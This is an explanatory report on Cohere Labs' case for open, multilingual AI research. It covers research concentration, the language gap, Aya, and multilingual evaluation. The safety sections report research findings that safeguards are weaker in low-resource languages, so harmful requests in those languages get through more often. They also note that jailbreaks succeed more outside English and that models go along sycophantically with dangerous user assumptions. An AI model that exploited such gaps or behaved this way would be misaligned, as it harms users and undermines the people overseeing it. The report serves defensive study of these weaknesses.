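# Cohere Labs' Case for Open, Multilingual and Widely Shared AI Research

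## The lab and the argument it makes

Cohere Labs is the research lab of Cohere, a Canadian company that builds large language models (AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text) and sells them to businesses and governments. The lab publishes machine learning research, releases models and datasets for anyone to download, and runs a community through which people outside the company join its projects. It was called Cohere For AI until April 2025. Its largest project is Aya, a multilingual effort that gave its name to a series of datasets and models.

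The lab's leaders also believe that AI research involves too few countries and languages, and that open collaboration across borders would let more people benefit from AI and shape it. Cohere Labs describes its mission as "changing where, how, and by whom breakthroughs happen".

### From volunteer group to company lab

The lab grew out of for.ai, a collaboration that friends, classmates and engineers started in 2017 so that people early in their careers could work with experienced researchers. Two of its founders, Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang, later co-founded Cohere, and in June 2022 the company revived the group with far more resources. Sara Hooker came from Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research labs, to run it. In the launch announcement from Cohere For AI (2022), she said the lab would "reimagine how, where, and by whom research is done", and the lab has described its mission in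 nearly the same words since.

Hooker left in September 2025 and started Adaption Labs, which works on AI that adapts cheaply, as BetaKit reported in *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup*. Her successor was Marzieh Fadaee, a machine translation specialist who had joined Cohere in early 2023.

The lab's legal status is less clear. At the launch, VentureBeat reported that the lab was structured as a nonprofit, would rely on Cohere for money and resources, and would keep a "distinct separation" from the company to protect its independence. In April 2025, Cohere Labs still introduced itself in *Exploring the unknown, together* as Cohere's "non-profit research lab". By September 2026, the same introduction, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, no longer included the word "non-profit". In two recent job advertisements, Cohere (2026) for a research scientist and *Research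 Engineer*, Cohere calls the lab its "dedicated research arm".

That phrase alone proves little, since The Logic, a Canadian business publication, wrote of a "non-profit research arm" in 2025. Nor does the omission of "non-profit" prove that the lab's legal form has changed. But the evidence for its earlier non-profit status is also thin. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Cohere*, a university page about a partner, calls the lab a "registered non-profit", but no registry entry has been found to confirm this. Cohere clearly funds the lab and increasingly runs it. Joelle Pineau, whom Cohere hired in 2025 to direct both research and product development, oversees the lab, as BetaKit reported in *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*. The lab's Hugging Face account now also carries Cohere's product models.

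### Four claims

A theory of change is an organisation's account of how its activities will produce the outcome it wants. The lab's public statements between 2022 and 2026 amount to one with four claims. The list is a reconstruction, and the lab does not lay its case out this way:

1. AI research is concentrated in a few countries, institutions and languages.
2. This leaves most languages worse served by AI, and less safe.
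3. Open collaboration supplies knowledge that the field is missing and lets new researchers in.
4. Cheaper models let more people use AI and adapt it.

Someone can accept that research is concentrated and still doubt that open collaboration is the cure, so each claim needs evidence of its own.

#### Concentration

On launch day, Hooker made the case about concentration to VentureBeat. The usual way into machine learning, she said, ran through an undergraduate degree, a master's and a doctorate, in places that offer few openings. She wanted "more points of entry". Asked where the lab should be in a year or two, she said she would be happy if "a talented, brilliant engineer" in a part of the world without access joined one of its educational programmes. That measure of success is a low bar, since a single engineer would meet it. It also covers only entry, not whether newcomers end up leading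 projects or choosing the questions.

Concentration is unfair to that engineer, and Hooker thinks it is also bad for science. In the Carnegie Council's podcast interview *Responsible AI & the Ethical Trade-offs of Large Models, with Sara Hooker* (2024), she described what she calls the hardware lottery, in which a research idea succeeds partly because it suits the available chips. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, succeeded only after decades, when small research groups adapted graphics processors designed for video games. Chip makers now tune their designs to neural networks, so it is hard to show that a rival idea works if it needs different hardware. Hooker made a similar point about social circles to Fortune in March 2025, saying that Silicon Valley can foster mediocre ideas because so many people there attend the same dinner parties. These arguments give a reason to expect that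 a field concentrated in one place will miss some good ideas, though they don't establish that researchers elsewhere have better ones.

The lab's training programmes and its hiring follow from this claim. The programmes are free, and the lab supplies the computing power that participants need. By 2025 it had senior research staff in Brazil, Colombia, Germany, Denmark and the United States. Cohere Labs says its research pathways "don't assume proximity, pedigree, or privilege". The most intensive is the Scholars Program, which the lab advertised in Cohere Labs' *Research Scholar* as an eight-month, full-time apprenticeship open to people without academic experience. Its last advertised cohort ran from January to August 2026. In November 2026 the programme's page, Cohere Labs' *Scholars Program*, listed applications as "currently closed" and directed visitors to the open science community.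 The lab has not announced there that the programme has ended, and applications normally open in August for a January start, so they would usually be closed by November.

#### The language gap

In June 2024 the lab turned to how concentration affects languages. Cohere Labs' *Policy Primer* (2024) is a short paper for officials on the language gap, the difference in AI quality, cost and safety between a few languages, including English, and most others. Many of the disadvantaged languages are low-resource, which means they have little digital text, few datasets and little research. A low-resource language can still have a great many speakers.

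The primer lists three consequences of poor language coverage. Communities fall behind as services come to depend on models that do not cover their languages. Models with little linguistic diversity reproduce Anglo-centric and North American viewpoints. All language models also become less safe, including for people who use only English.

The safety argument is that developers train models mostly in English to refuse harmful requests, so someone who wants a forbidden answer can ask in a language where the model has had little of that training. An ordinary speaker of that language may also get harmful output without looking for it. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, treat the deliberate and accidental cases separately and complain that the large international safety efforts make no prominent mention of languages. Their examples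 include the commitments that sixteen AI companies signed at Seoul in 2024 and the drafting of a code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

Their paper also gives the lab's fullest account of what causes the gap. Text is scarce and often of poor quality, especially for instruction tuning, where the available datasets are almost entirely in English. Instruction tuning is further training on example requests and answers that teaches a model to follow instructions. Computing power is unevenly spread. Few researchers come from the affected communities, for reasons that range from weak economic incentives to past or present political oppression. Companies rarely disclose how much work they put into each language, so outsiders cannot easily tell which languages a model really supports.

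Peppin and colleagues expect the gap to reinforce itself. Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models, and good synthetic text exists mainly for languages that already have good models. Developers also use models to grade other models, and those grades are probably least reliable in the languages that most need checking. The gap also means that users of many non-Latin scripts pay more. The cost of processing text depends on how many units, called tokens, a model splits it into, and the same sentence takes more tokens in those scripts.

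The point about synthetic data is in tension with another part of the paper. Looking back on Aya, the authors credit translated and synthetic data with much of the project's coverage, and they defend machine translation against colleagues who consider it too poor to use. The two points can both be true, because translated text may lift a language from no support to some while languages with strong models pull further ahead. The gap would then narrow if measured by how many languages a model handles, but widen if measured by how well it handles them.

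The primer asked governments for money for multilingual research, support for datasets, more sharing of knowledge, and recognition that multilingual work makes all models safer. The 2025 recommendations are more exact:

- Public bodies should encourage open test sets, some translated so that scores are comparable across languages and some written for one language in particular.
- They should fund long-term annotation work in endangered languages.
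- They should encourage companies to report which languages each model supports and how well it performs in each.
- They should check published safety reports for the languages that the reports leave out.
- They should give researchers funding and computing power for this work, above all in regions where computing power is hardest to get.

Nine of the paper's sixteen authors listed Cohere, not the lab, as their affiliation. Cohere sells multilingual models, so it stands to gain from public money for multilingual research. Still, the request for disclosure would apply to Cohere as much as to its competitors.

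The language-gap claim led to the lab's best-known outputs, the Aya datasets and models. It also led to work on evaluation, because many languages had no test set. Global-MMLU translates a widely used exam for language models and labels the questions that depend on local knowledge. For another dataset, native speakers of eight languages wrote harmful prompts and marked each harm as "global" if people everywhere would recognise it, or "local" if it depended on a particular culture or history.

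#### Open collaboration

In World Summit AI's *Multilingual AI's Longitude Problem*, a September 2026 interview, Fadaee explained why openness should be the remedy. She accepts that computing power is bound to be centralised, but says the expertise a global model needs is "very distributed". Her test of a model is whether native speakers find it "a little bit weird and unnatural" in their own language. The fault may be a missing fact about their history, or a verb that has the right meaning but is wrong for the social situation. A lab may not know to look for that second kind of error unless a speaker points it out.

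The lab uses "open science" to mean research that outsiders can take part in and whose papers, data, code or models are public. Aya was also participatory research, because speakers of the languages involved, some 3,000 collaborators in all, helped produce it. Hooker called the arrangement a "hybrid lab", in which full-time staff with industrial computing power work with many outside collaborators.

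The obvious objection is that a company can buy distributed knowledge, as Cohere Labs did when it paid the native speakers who wrote its harmful prompts. A closed lab could hire annotators in a hundred countries and publish nothing. For the claim to hold, open collaboration has to add something that wages do not, perhaps by reaching languages for which nobody sells annotation, or by turning contributors into researchers. Fadaee points to outside scrutiny, saying that openness "brings its own accountability and transparency and safety". She also says the industry has been getting less open for a couple of years.

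#### Cheaper models

From the start, the lab planned to make machine learning more accessible by reducing the computing power it needs, as Hooker told VentureBeat in 2022. Peppin and colleagues connect this goal to languages through the "low-resource double bind", researchers' term for the way scarce data and scarce computing power tend to occur together. A better model for a language with scarce data is of little use if it runs only on hardware that nobody nearby can afford.

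The lab has mostly responded with smaller models. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. Some of the Aya models have eight billion, few enough to fit on a single graphics processor. Tiny Aya, released in February 2026, has 3.35 billion, covers more than 70 languages and can run offline on everyday devices. Quantization reduces memory use further by storing each parameter with fewer bits. The lab also put Aya on WhatsApp, because people in much of the Global South (the lower-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania) go online by phone rather than by laptop.

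The lab's claim covers adapting a model as well as running it. For adaptation, the lab relies on open weights, which means anyone can download the trained parameters, although the licence may still forbid some uses. Fadaee advises small teams working on an underserved language to build a good test set with native speakers, start from an existing open model, and consider scale later.

### Who benefits and who decides

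The lab's mission has two aims, and either can be achieved without the other. It wants more people to benefit from AI, through models that work in their languages at prices they can afford. It also wants more people to have a say in what researchers study, what goes into the training data, what counts as harm, and the terms on which models are released.

A company could give Swahili speakers an excellent model without consulting any of them. The lab's own experience makes this easier to imagine, because if machine translation can supply much of the training data for a language, a developer has less need of the people who speak it. Those people would benefit from the model, but the company would still make the decisions about it.

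Conversely, a training programme could bring in researchers from a hundred countries who go on to study optimisation or AI agents at large American institutions. The field would then draw its decision-makers from more countries, but people back home might notice no difference in the AI they use. Cohere Labs' *Charting new paths* lists Stanford and Nvidia among the places where former scholars went.

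Much of the lab's work falls somewhere in between. In Aya, volunteers could lead the effort for their own language as "Language Ambassadors", which gave them influence over the data, though that is less than a say in a model's design or licence. The speakers who sorted harms into global and local made a decision that mattered, because such labels can shape what a model learns to refuse. Open weights go furthest in one respect, since anyone who downloads a model can retrain it without the lab's approval. But that freedom is of little use without skills and hardware, so the claim about openness here depends on the training programmes and on cheap models.

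Peppin and colleagues mostly recommend measures that improve what people receive, such as datasets, disclosure and better tests. Their recommendations of research money and computing power for neglected regions come closest to shifting who makes decisions. The list doesn't address whether language communities should own their data or approve its uses.

### Priorities since 2025

In November 2025 the lab still listed "Multilingual" first among the questions it was especially focused on, ahead of multimodal models, efficiency, inference and social impact. Its July 2026 advertisement for a research scientist lists efficiency, optimization, reasoning, multimodality, agentic systems and human–AI collaboration, but not multilingual work. One advertisement is weak evidence of a change in focus, because it describes the person the lab wants to hire and not its whole programme. Tiny Aya had also come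 out only five months before, and Fadaee's interview that September was almost entirely about languages.

The lab has taken on new subjects. Its Future(s) of Work programme combines machine learning, economics, design and ethics to study how AI changes jobs. For the programme's main dataset, Cohere collected more than 694,000 tools for AI agents from public servers built on a common standard for connecting models to software, and matched them to the tasks that make up occupations. The programme's map of jobs is based on O*NET, a database of the American labour market. That is a curious starting point for a lab that criticises AI research for its American defaults, although it may only reflect which countries have good data.

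The parent company has moved more visibly, towards what it calls sovereign AI. The phrase usually means AI that a government or firm can run under its own control and its own laws, without depending on a foreign provider. In August 2025 the Government of Canada announced an agreement for Cohere to help build AI services for the public administration (*Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*, 2025). Cohere has since made a deal with the German company Aleph Alpha for a "transatlantic" sovereign AI business with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. It also plans to buy AISLE to add security for companies and governments.

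Sovereign AI and the lab's argument both start from unease about dependence on a few American firms, and a state that wants its own AI usually wants it in its own language. But the customers for sovereign AI are governments and large companies, so control goes to whoever can pay for it, and the priorities may differ from the lab's. For example, Peppin and colleagues had warned that French training data tends to reflect France and neglect Quebec and Senegal. In 2026 Cohere and Mila, a Montreal research institute, announced a partnership on the French of Quebec. Senegal has no government contract with Cohere on the scale of Canada's to draw the company's attention, so whether its French gets the same treatment will probably depend on the lab and its volunteers.

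### Gomez's essay on an AI cartel

On 13 September 2026 Gomez, now Cohere's chief executive, published an essay on the company's blog, *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He writes that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who sets them. He argues that Silicon Valley's dominant companies are using fear to win exemptions from competition law so that they can set safety standards for everyone else, and he calls this a cartel.

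Gomez supports his argument with two historical cases. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms whose bond ratings would count under its rules, but it never published criteria for other firms to qualify. Bond issuers paid the firms that rated their bonds. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In the second case, European car makers obtained an exemption in 1985 after arguing that cars were too complex and too dangerous for outsiders to sell and service freely. Both cases support Gomez's point that a safety rationale can protect incumbents, but whether the AI companies' proposals would do the same depends on the details of those proposals.

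Gomez and his lab agree that a small group in one place should not settle the future of AI for the world. But the lab is concerned with the exclusion of people who speak neglected languages or hope to do research far from the usual universities, while Cohere's essay is mainly about the exclusion of other companies and their countries. Letting more parties write the rules could leave an engineer in a place without access no better off than she was in 2022.

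Cohere has money at stake as well. It competes with the companies that Gomez attacks, and standards written by those companies could raise its costs or shut it out of contracts. Gomez says it sells to banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries, whose purchases can depend on a safety standard. The IJF, a Canadian investigative newsroom, reported that Cohere has spent about $1 million on lobbying in Canada, the United States, Europe and Britain since 2023, and that it has received nearly $250 million from the Canadian government. These interests are a reason to judge the essay on its historical cases rather than on the lab's reputation for openness, though they don't make Gomez wrong about cartels.

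The company itself has begun to merge the two arguments. A Cohere post of 4 December 2026 contrasts "AI cartels" with the company's commitment to open science. Its example is the lab's grants, including one for a Toronto nonprofit tool that helps frontline workers find housing and food support. According to Cohere Labs' *Catalyst Grant Program*, the grants provide access to Cohere's models through the company's own interface. This access is free and useful to recipients, but it leaves Cohere in control of the models.

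## Measurements of concentration and the language gap

Several groups have counted where AI research comes from, and their results support Cohere Labs' claim that it is concentrated. How concentrated it looks depends on whether one counts datasets, papers, models or chips. Other groups have tested how models behave in different languages, but the language gap is harder to measure because the usual tests are flawed.

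### Where datasets come from

The longest record covers training data. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) audited 3,916 public datasets from 1990 to 2024. Hooker, who then ran the lab, was a co-author. The audit linked each dataset to the countries where the organisations that made it have their headquarters. North American and European organisations had produced 93% of the text and about 60% of the hours of speech and video, while African and South American organisations had produced less than 0.2% of each.

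To see whether this was changing, they used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when every country has an equal share, to 1, when one country has everything. It was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video, and none had changed significantly since 2013. Over the same period, the number of countries and languages in the data kept rising. The Aya Collection, one of the lab's own datasets, helped raise the language count in 2023, but the shares stayed about as unequal because most newer datasets contain a single language.

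The audit leaves out data that companies keep private, and for text it covers only data developers use after a model's initial training. It also can't separate who made a dataset from whom it is about, and these can differ, as when a university in Berlin collects Yoruba data.

Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026), in *AtlasNLP*, did separate the two. They catalogued 13,462 dataset contributions from the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language technology, and recorded which country each dataset represents and where the institutions that produced it are based. Five countries (the United States, China, India, Britain and Germany) accounted for 36% of the links between datasets and the countries they represent, while 39 of 197 countries had none. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough data to compare, most datasets about the country involved no institution based there. Nigerian institutions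 took part in 22% of the datasets about Nigeria and Egyptian institutions in 11% of those about Egypt, against 75% for China. This is probably the best evidence for the half of the lab's argument that concerns who shapes AI, because it suggests that for many countries, institutions elsewhere usually choose what data to collect.

However, the atlas has large gaps. Nwatu and colleagues could firmly assign a country to only 18% of the records. Datasets that include English are more common among the rest, so the counts may well understate the American and British shares. If a country's entry is empty, the archive documents no datasets for it, but some may be published elsewhere.

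Language labels don't fill these gaps, because people in many countries can speak the same language. France, Switzerland and Canada account for about 63% of the country links among French-language datasets. This fits the lab's warning about the neglect of Senegalese French better than its warning about Quebec French.

### Papers, models and computing power

Research papers come from more places than datasets do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics on AI, puts China's share of AI papers in 2024 at 17.8%, Europe's at 11.1%, India's at 7.6% and the United States' at 7.3%. Latin America and the Caribbean had 1.2%, and sub-Saharan Africa, home to about 15% of the world's people, had 0.8%. The "Global South" is too broad a category for the lab's first claim, because it includes both India, a lower-middle-income country that slightly outpublished the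 United States, and sub-Saharan Africa, which published far fewer papers.

Those shares cover English-language papers only, and more than a third of these papers have no origin listed in the database. If the unlabelled papers were split among regions in the same proportions as the rest, sub-Saharan Africa's share would still be only about 1.3%. Highly cited papers come from fewer places. American institutions contributed to 46 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, down from 64 in 2021, and Chinese institutions to 41, up from 33.

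Leading models are even more concentrated. The AI Index uses a list kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. Of the 95 notable models on the list for 2025, American institutions had a part in 50, Chinese institutions in 30 and South Korean institutions in five. Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 between them. Epoch AI's curators choose models partly for record-breaking performance and high citation counts, which favours developers with large budgets. Stanford HAI also reports a broader count that includes smaller models, with 1,618 from the United States, 849 from China and only two from Latin America. It includes none from sub-Saharan Africa and omits several published models for African languages, among them AfriBERTa and AfroLM.

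Access to the leading models is also narrowing, as Fadaee says. In 2025 developers offered 45 of the 95 models through an API, which lets customers use a model running on the developer's computers. Such releases have increased steadily since 2020. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the models, so outsiders can't examine how those models were trained, even if they can question them in Swahili.

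Computing power is the most unevenly distributed of all. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. An earlier estimate in Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, which covered only large clusters of AI chips, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15% as of May 2025. For poorer countries, the clearest figures are in the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025), which covers data centres that rent space to many customers, whether or not they use it for AI. High-income countries have 77% of that capacity, lower-middle-income countries 5%, and low-income countries less than 0.1%.

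*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it, because customers can rent many of these systems over the internet. A researcher in Malawi could train a model on chips in Virginia, but she would need foreign currency and a good connection, and only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet. The owners of the chips would still decide the price and the terms. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

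None of these counts shows that concentration causes AI to be worse for most speakers. Nwatu and colleagues found that countries with more universities appear in more datasets (a correlation of 0.65), which links research capacity to data but not to the quality of a model's answers.

### Is scale closing the gap?

Someone could accept all of these figures and still expect the language gap to disappear. Large commercial models learn from text in many languages, and some of what they learn in one carries over to others. On this view, each larger model should improve in Swahili as well as English, so it hardly matters that the company building it is in San Francisco.

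Usage data offers some support for this. The World Bank reports that more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam. People there evidently find a large American model worth using. But traffic figures don't record the language of a conversation, and many Indians may be writing in English. Use per person is still much higher in high-income countries, which have 17% of the world's population.

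Fadaee answers, in her interview with World Summit AI, that averages hide the languages that models serve worst. When developers reduce performance to one number, she says, "what you lose is the long tail of performance". A model that scores 90% in 45 languages and 40% in five others averages 85%. If its successor scores 95% in the 45 but does no better in the other five, the average still rises to 89.5%. Languages that aren't in the test don't affect the average, however badly the model handles them.

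She explains how a rising average could mislead, but she doesn't show that models have stopped improving in the worst-served languages. They might be improving fastest in those languages, where they have the most room to improve. To find out, one would need separate scores in each language for successive frontier models, and Peppin and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers don't report these consistently. Their own statement that models do worse outside English relies on studies of models that companies have since replaced. The size of the gap in the best models of late 2026 is therefore uncertain, and it may not be as wide as it was in 2023.

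The supply of text is a clearer limit on scale. Peppin and colleagues put the number of languages with easily available data at around 1,500, out of more than 7,000. A larger model can make better use of a small amount of text, but it can't learn from text that nobody has written or digitised. The scale objection is probably strong for widely written languages such as Indonesian or Vietnamese, but it is much weaker for the thousands of languages with almost nothing online. Companies' incentives also matter for these languages. Christian Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat, argues in an article for CEPA, a think tank, that market forces have not directed money to them and are unlikely to. He also thinks it is unrealistic to call for large investments in thousands of languages, and wants governments to set criteria for choosing among them.

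### Translated tests

Even when scores for each language exist, they can mislead, because many multilingual tests are translated from English. The best-known source is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that ranges from school mathematics to professional law. *Translating Safety*, a policy paper from the lab (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024), reports that the lab's researchers examined MMLU's questions for the Global-MMLU project and found that about 28% require specific knowledge of Western culture. Of the geography questions, 84.9% concern only North America or Europe.

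Translating a question about American constitutional law into Yoruba doesn't change its subject. A model trained mostly on English text may answer it correctly even if it can't answer questions about Nigerian law, so a high score on translated questions can overstate how useful the model is in Lagos. The score also doesn't reflect any regional knowledge a model does have.

Models with the same overall score can perform very differently on different kinds of questions. Two models could both score 80% on MMLU if one correctly answered all the questions about Western culture and 72% of the rest, while the other correctly answered only 29% of the questions about Western culture and all of the rest. Global-MMLU labels the questions that depend on culture, so researchers can compare models with and without them.

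Translation errors can instead make the gap look wider than it is, because a model may fail a garbled question despite knowing both the language and the answer. A translated test can therefore both overstate and understate a model's ability in the same language, and readers can't tell from the total score which error is larger. Tests that native speakers write from scratch avoid both problems, but they make it harder to compare languages.

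### The price of a sentence

Researchers call the extra cost of languages that need more tokens a "token tax", as Schlaepfer notes.

The question "Where is the hospital?" shows where the tax comes from. It has 22 characters, and the Hindi version, "अस्पताल कहाँ है?", has 16, counting vowel signs separately. But in the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Hindi character takes three, so the English question takes 22 bytes and the Hindi one 42. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, typically starts from bytes and joins the sequences that were frequent in the text its designers gave it.

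If the designers used plenty of English text, each common English word becomes one token, and the English question takes five tokens, including the question mark. The count for Hindi depends on how much Hindi text they used. The Hindi question takes four tokens if the tokenizer has learned all three words, and 42 if it has learned no Hindi sequences.

At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, a health service that received ten million such questions would pay $250 to process them in English. In Hindi it would pay $200 with the first tokenizer and $2,100 with the second. Real tokenizers fall between these extremes. A developer who builds a service in Hindi pays for any extra tokens, though people who use a free chatbot do not. The extra tokens also make the model slower to respond.

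Peppin and colleagues based their claim that non-Latin scripts cost more on 2023 measurements of ChatGPT. Developers have introduced new tokenizers since, so those figures don't give today's prices. The hospital example suggests that the penalty is a design choice that a company can largely undo by using more Hindi text. Doing this for thousands of languages at once is harder because a tokenizer has a limited vocabulary, and each word added for one language takes up room that another could have used.

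### Safety in other languages

Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers. Twenty languages are about 0.3% of those in use, although the 20 most spoken account for a far larger share of the world's people. The Forum also agrees with Cohere Labs that developers do most safety training in English.

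Researchers have mostly found weaker safeguards in languages with less data. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 gave both harmful answers and irrelevant answers more often in low-resource languages. To fix this, they trained a model on translated examples of good and bad responses, which made it safer in high-resource languages but little or no safer in low-resource ones. A likely reason is that the model was too weak in those languages to begin with, in which case more safety examples won't be enough.

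GPT-4 is several generations old, but *MPO* (2025) reports a similar pattern in three newer open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. The researchers machine-translated 100 safety questions, each with a better and a worse answer, to compare six languages. The models preferred the better answer much less strongly in the lower-resource languages. These models have only seven to nine billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

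Machine translation is a weakness in such experiments because a harmful request can lose its harmful meaning in translation. A harmless reply is then no evidence that the model is safe, and the true gap may be larger than the measured one. According to *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026), existing benchmarks also check only whether a model refuses a request, so they miss conversations in which it goes along with a user's dangerous assumption.

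The grading can also be unreliable. In a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, government bodies from several countries translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and had human experts and language models grade the responses. Models were consistently weakest at resisting jailbreaks, prompts meant to bypass their safeguards, especially outside English. Human and model graders disagreed most in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has an enormous amount of digital text, so a shortage of data can't fully explain unreliable automated grading, and developers would be unwise to trust it even in well-supported languages.

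It is also unclear which part of a chatbot fails. A commercial chatbot combines a model with separate filters that screen requests and answers, and the Frontier Model Forum says that the model, the filters or both may be weaker outside English. A developer has to test them separately to know which to fix.

Governments and companies have begun to address the language gap. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 recognise the need for stronger multilingual capabilities and for evaluations in under-represented languages and cultures. The lab was one of several groups asking for this. Peppin and colleagues had criticised the earlier Seoul commitments for neglecting languages, and the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of shared research priorities, also called for more work on multilingual safety. Five months after New Delhi, the Forum still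 described public tests for the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks, as especially concentrated in English.

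## What the collaborative projects show

The lab's third claim is that open collaboration supplies knowledge the field lacks and lets new researchers in. The first Aya project is the best-documented test of this claim because its organisers published a detailed account, *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024), that includes much of what went wrong. The record of the later projects is thinner, mostly papers, author lists and success stories.

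### How Aya worked

The project set out to collect examples for instruction tuning from people fluent in the language. Volunteers worked on a website called the Aya Annotation Platform. They registered, chose the languages they knew, and could then do three things:

- **Write.** They composed a new request and answer, ideally about their own culture, history or region. The guidelines ruled out text from other language models.
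- **Edit.** They improved an existing pair. The lab loaded about a million machine-translated pairs for this purpose, and the volunteers' own pairs joined the queue.
- **Rate.** They compared someone else's edit with the original on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no noticeable difference.

The final dataset has 204,114 pairs in 65 languages. Volunteers wrote 138,844 of them from scratch. Most of the rest are edits of pairs that volunteers had written, and only 7,757 are corrected translations.

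A new pair earned two points and an edit up to three. Leaderboards ranked people by day, by week and by language, and the lab sent certificates and Aya clothing to those who reached 500, 1,000 or 5,000 contributions. Points like these reward volume, so halfway through the project the lab added a score that took quality into account:

score = (average rating − 3) × number of edits + (share of new pairs approved) × number of new pairs

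The first bracket never falls below zero. A volunteer who made 100 edits with an average rating of 4.2 and contributed 50 new pairs, 80% of which reviewers approved, would score 1.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 160. A volunteer whose 1,000 edits averaged a 3 would get no points for them.

Volunteers submitted more and wrote longer answers after the score was introduced. But length is a poor guide to quality, and its correlation with reviewers' approval was only 0.27. Reviewers approved about 81% of the newly written pairs, compared with about half of those from xP3, an older multilingual dataset. That is encouraging, but the reviewers came from the same group of volunteers as the writers.

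Over the year, 84 native speakers volunteered as Language Ambassadors, coordinated by six Regional Leads. The ambassadors recruited contributors, chose sources and spotted problems specific to their language. The Telugu ambassador made sure the data included Sathakams, a genre of poetry that Telugu children learn at school and that chatbots handled badly. Wolof was not among the 101 languages the lab had planned for, but it was included because enough Wolof speakers contributed. Volunteers also argued with the coordinators about which varieties counted as languages and which as dialects. A company that only ordered translations of English examples would probably have missed all of this, so these cases are good evidence for the "missing knowledge" half of the claim.

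### Who took part

The platform had 2,997 registered users in 119 countries. The lab's publicity calls them 3,000 "researchers", but the figure counts everyone who signed up, which required fluency in a language but no knowledge of AI. Peppin and colleagues retell the story of the project's thank-you gifts almost word for word, with "researchers" in place of the original's "volunteers". The new label makes the project look as if it brought thousands of people into research. It also hides the fact that people with no background in AI could contribute, which is what made Aya unusual.

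Nearly half of the registered users seem to have contributed nothing to the final dataset. Each language had an average of 24.75 annotators, which makes at most about 1,600 people across 65 languages, and fewer if some worked in more than one.

Of those who registered, 68.1% were men and 28.5% were women, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. India had the most registered users, with 346. About 46% of users reached the platform through a mobile browser, so a site that worked only on computers would have excluded many of them. At first, volunteers needed an account on Discord, a chat service that few people use in some countries. Registrations from several new countries jumped once the lab allowed Google accounts.

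Languages that the lab assigned to Asia received 58.8% of the contributions, and African languages received 27.4%. Languages from Europe, Latin America and elsewhere received the remaining 13.8%, although 42 of the 101 planned languages were European and only 14 were African. By contrast, Africa had a very small share in the audit by Longpre and colleagues, but that audit classifies by the location of an organisation's headquarters, so it would probably count most of Aya as North American.

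The number of pairs varies widely by language, with 14,597 in Malagasy and 79 in Kurdish. Very few people typically worked on each language. The median was 15 annotators, but in 12 languages five people or fewer supplied every example, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single person did. A model that learns to answer in Zulu from this dataset learns one person's vocabulary, opinions and idea of what is worth asking. Peer review also means little when a language has only one active contributor. Even in larger groups, it could miss problems. One person made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic, and many were extracts of text followed by their continuation, with no instruction to the model. The count of 65 languages is accurate, but it doesn't mean that 65 language communities took part in any broad sense.

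The average annotator was active on only five days, usually soon after joining, and few stayed for the whole year.

Power cuts and bad connections forced some volunteers to leave meetings early. A group of 35 Burmese speakers started strongly but withdrew because of the civil war in Myanmar, and the project's Armenian ambassador had to leave because of a conflict in Armenia. The lab could not get its gifts to volunteers in Somalia or Yemen, and sending one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost $294. An open project still depends on electricity, peace and free time, and these are often scarcest where language data is also scarce.

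### Local exams as a test of local knowledge

The lab and its community next helped build tests. For *INCLUDE* (2024), Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues worked with local contributors to collect exam questions in 44 languages from 52 countries. The lab led the project jointly with EPFL, a Swiss university. Because the questions come from local sources, they avoid the problems of tests translated from English. *Kaleidoscope* (2025) did the same for questions with images, covering 18 countries and 14 subject areas, with exams ranging from medicine to driving.

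*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the first of these, gives the clearest evidence that models lack knowledge that local people have. It contains more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages and separates regional facts that are well documented in English, such as major historical events, from those that appear mainly in local-language sources, such as folk practices or minor historical figures. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored on average 14.5 points lower on the second kind. GPT-5.5 scored 72.5% on these, compared with 86.1% on the first kind.

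The tested models as a group did no better than guessing on 13.6% of the regional questions, whether the question was in English or the original language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of these. GPT-5.5 sorted the questions, and human annotators agreed with it about 80% of the time, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the pattern held for every model.

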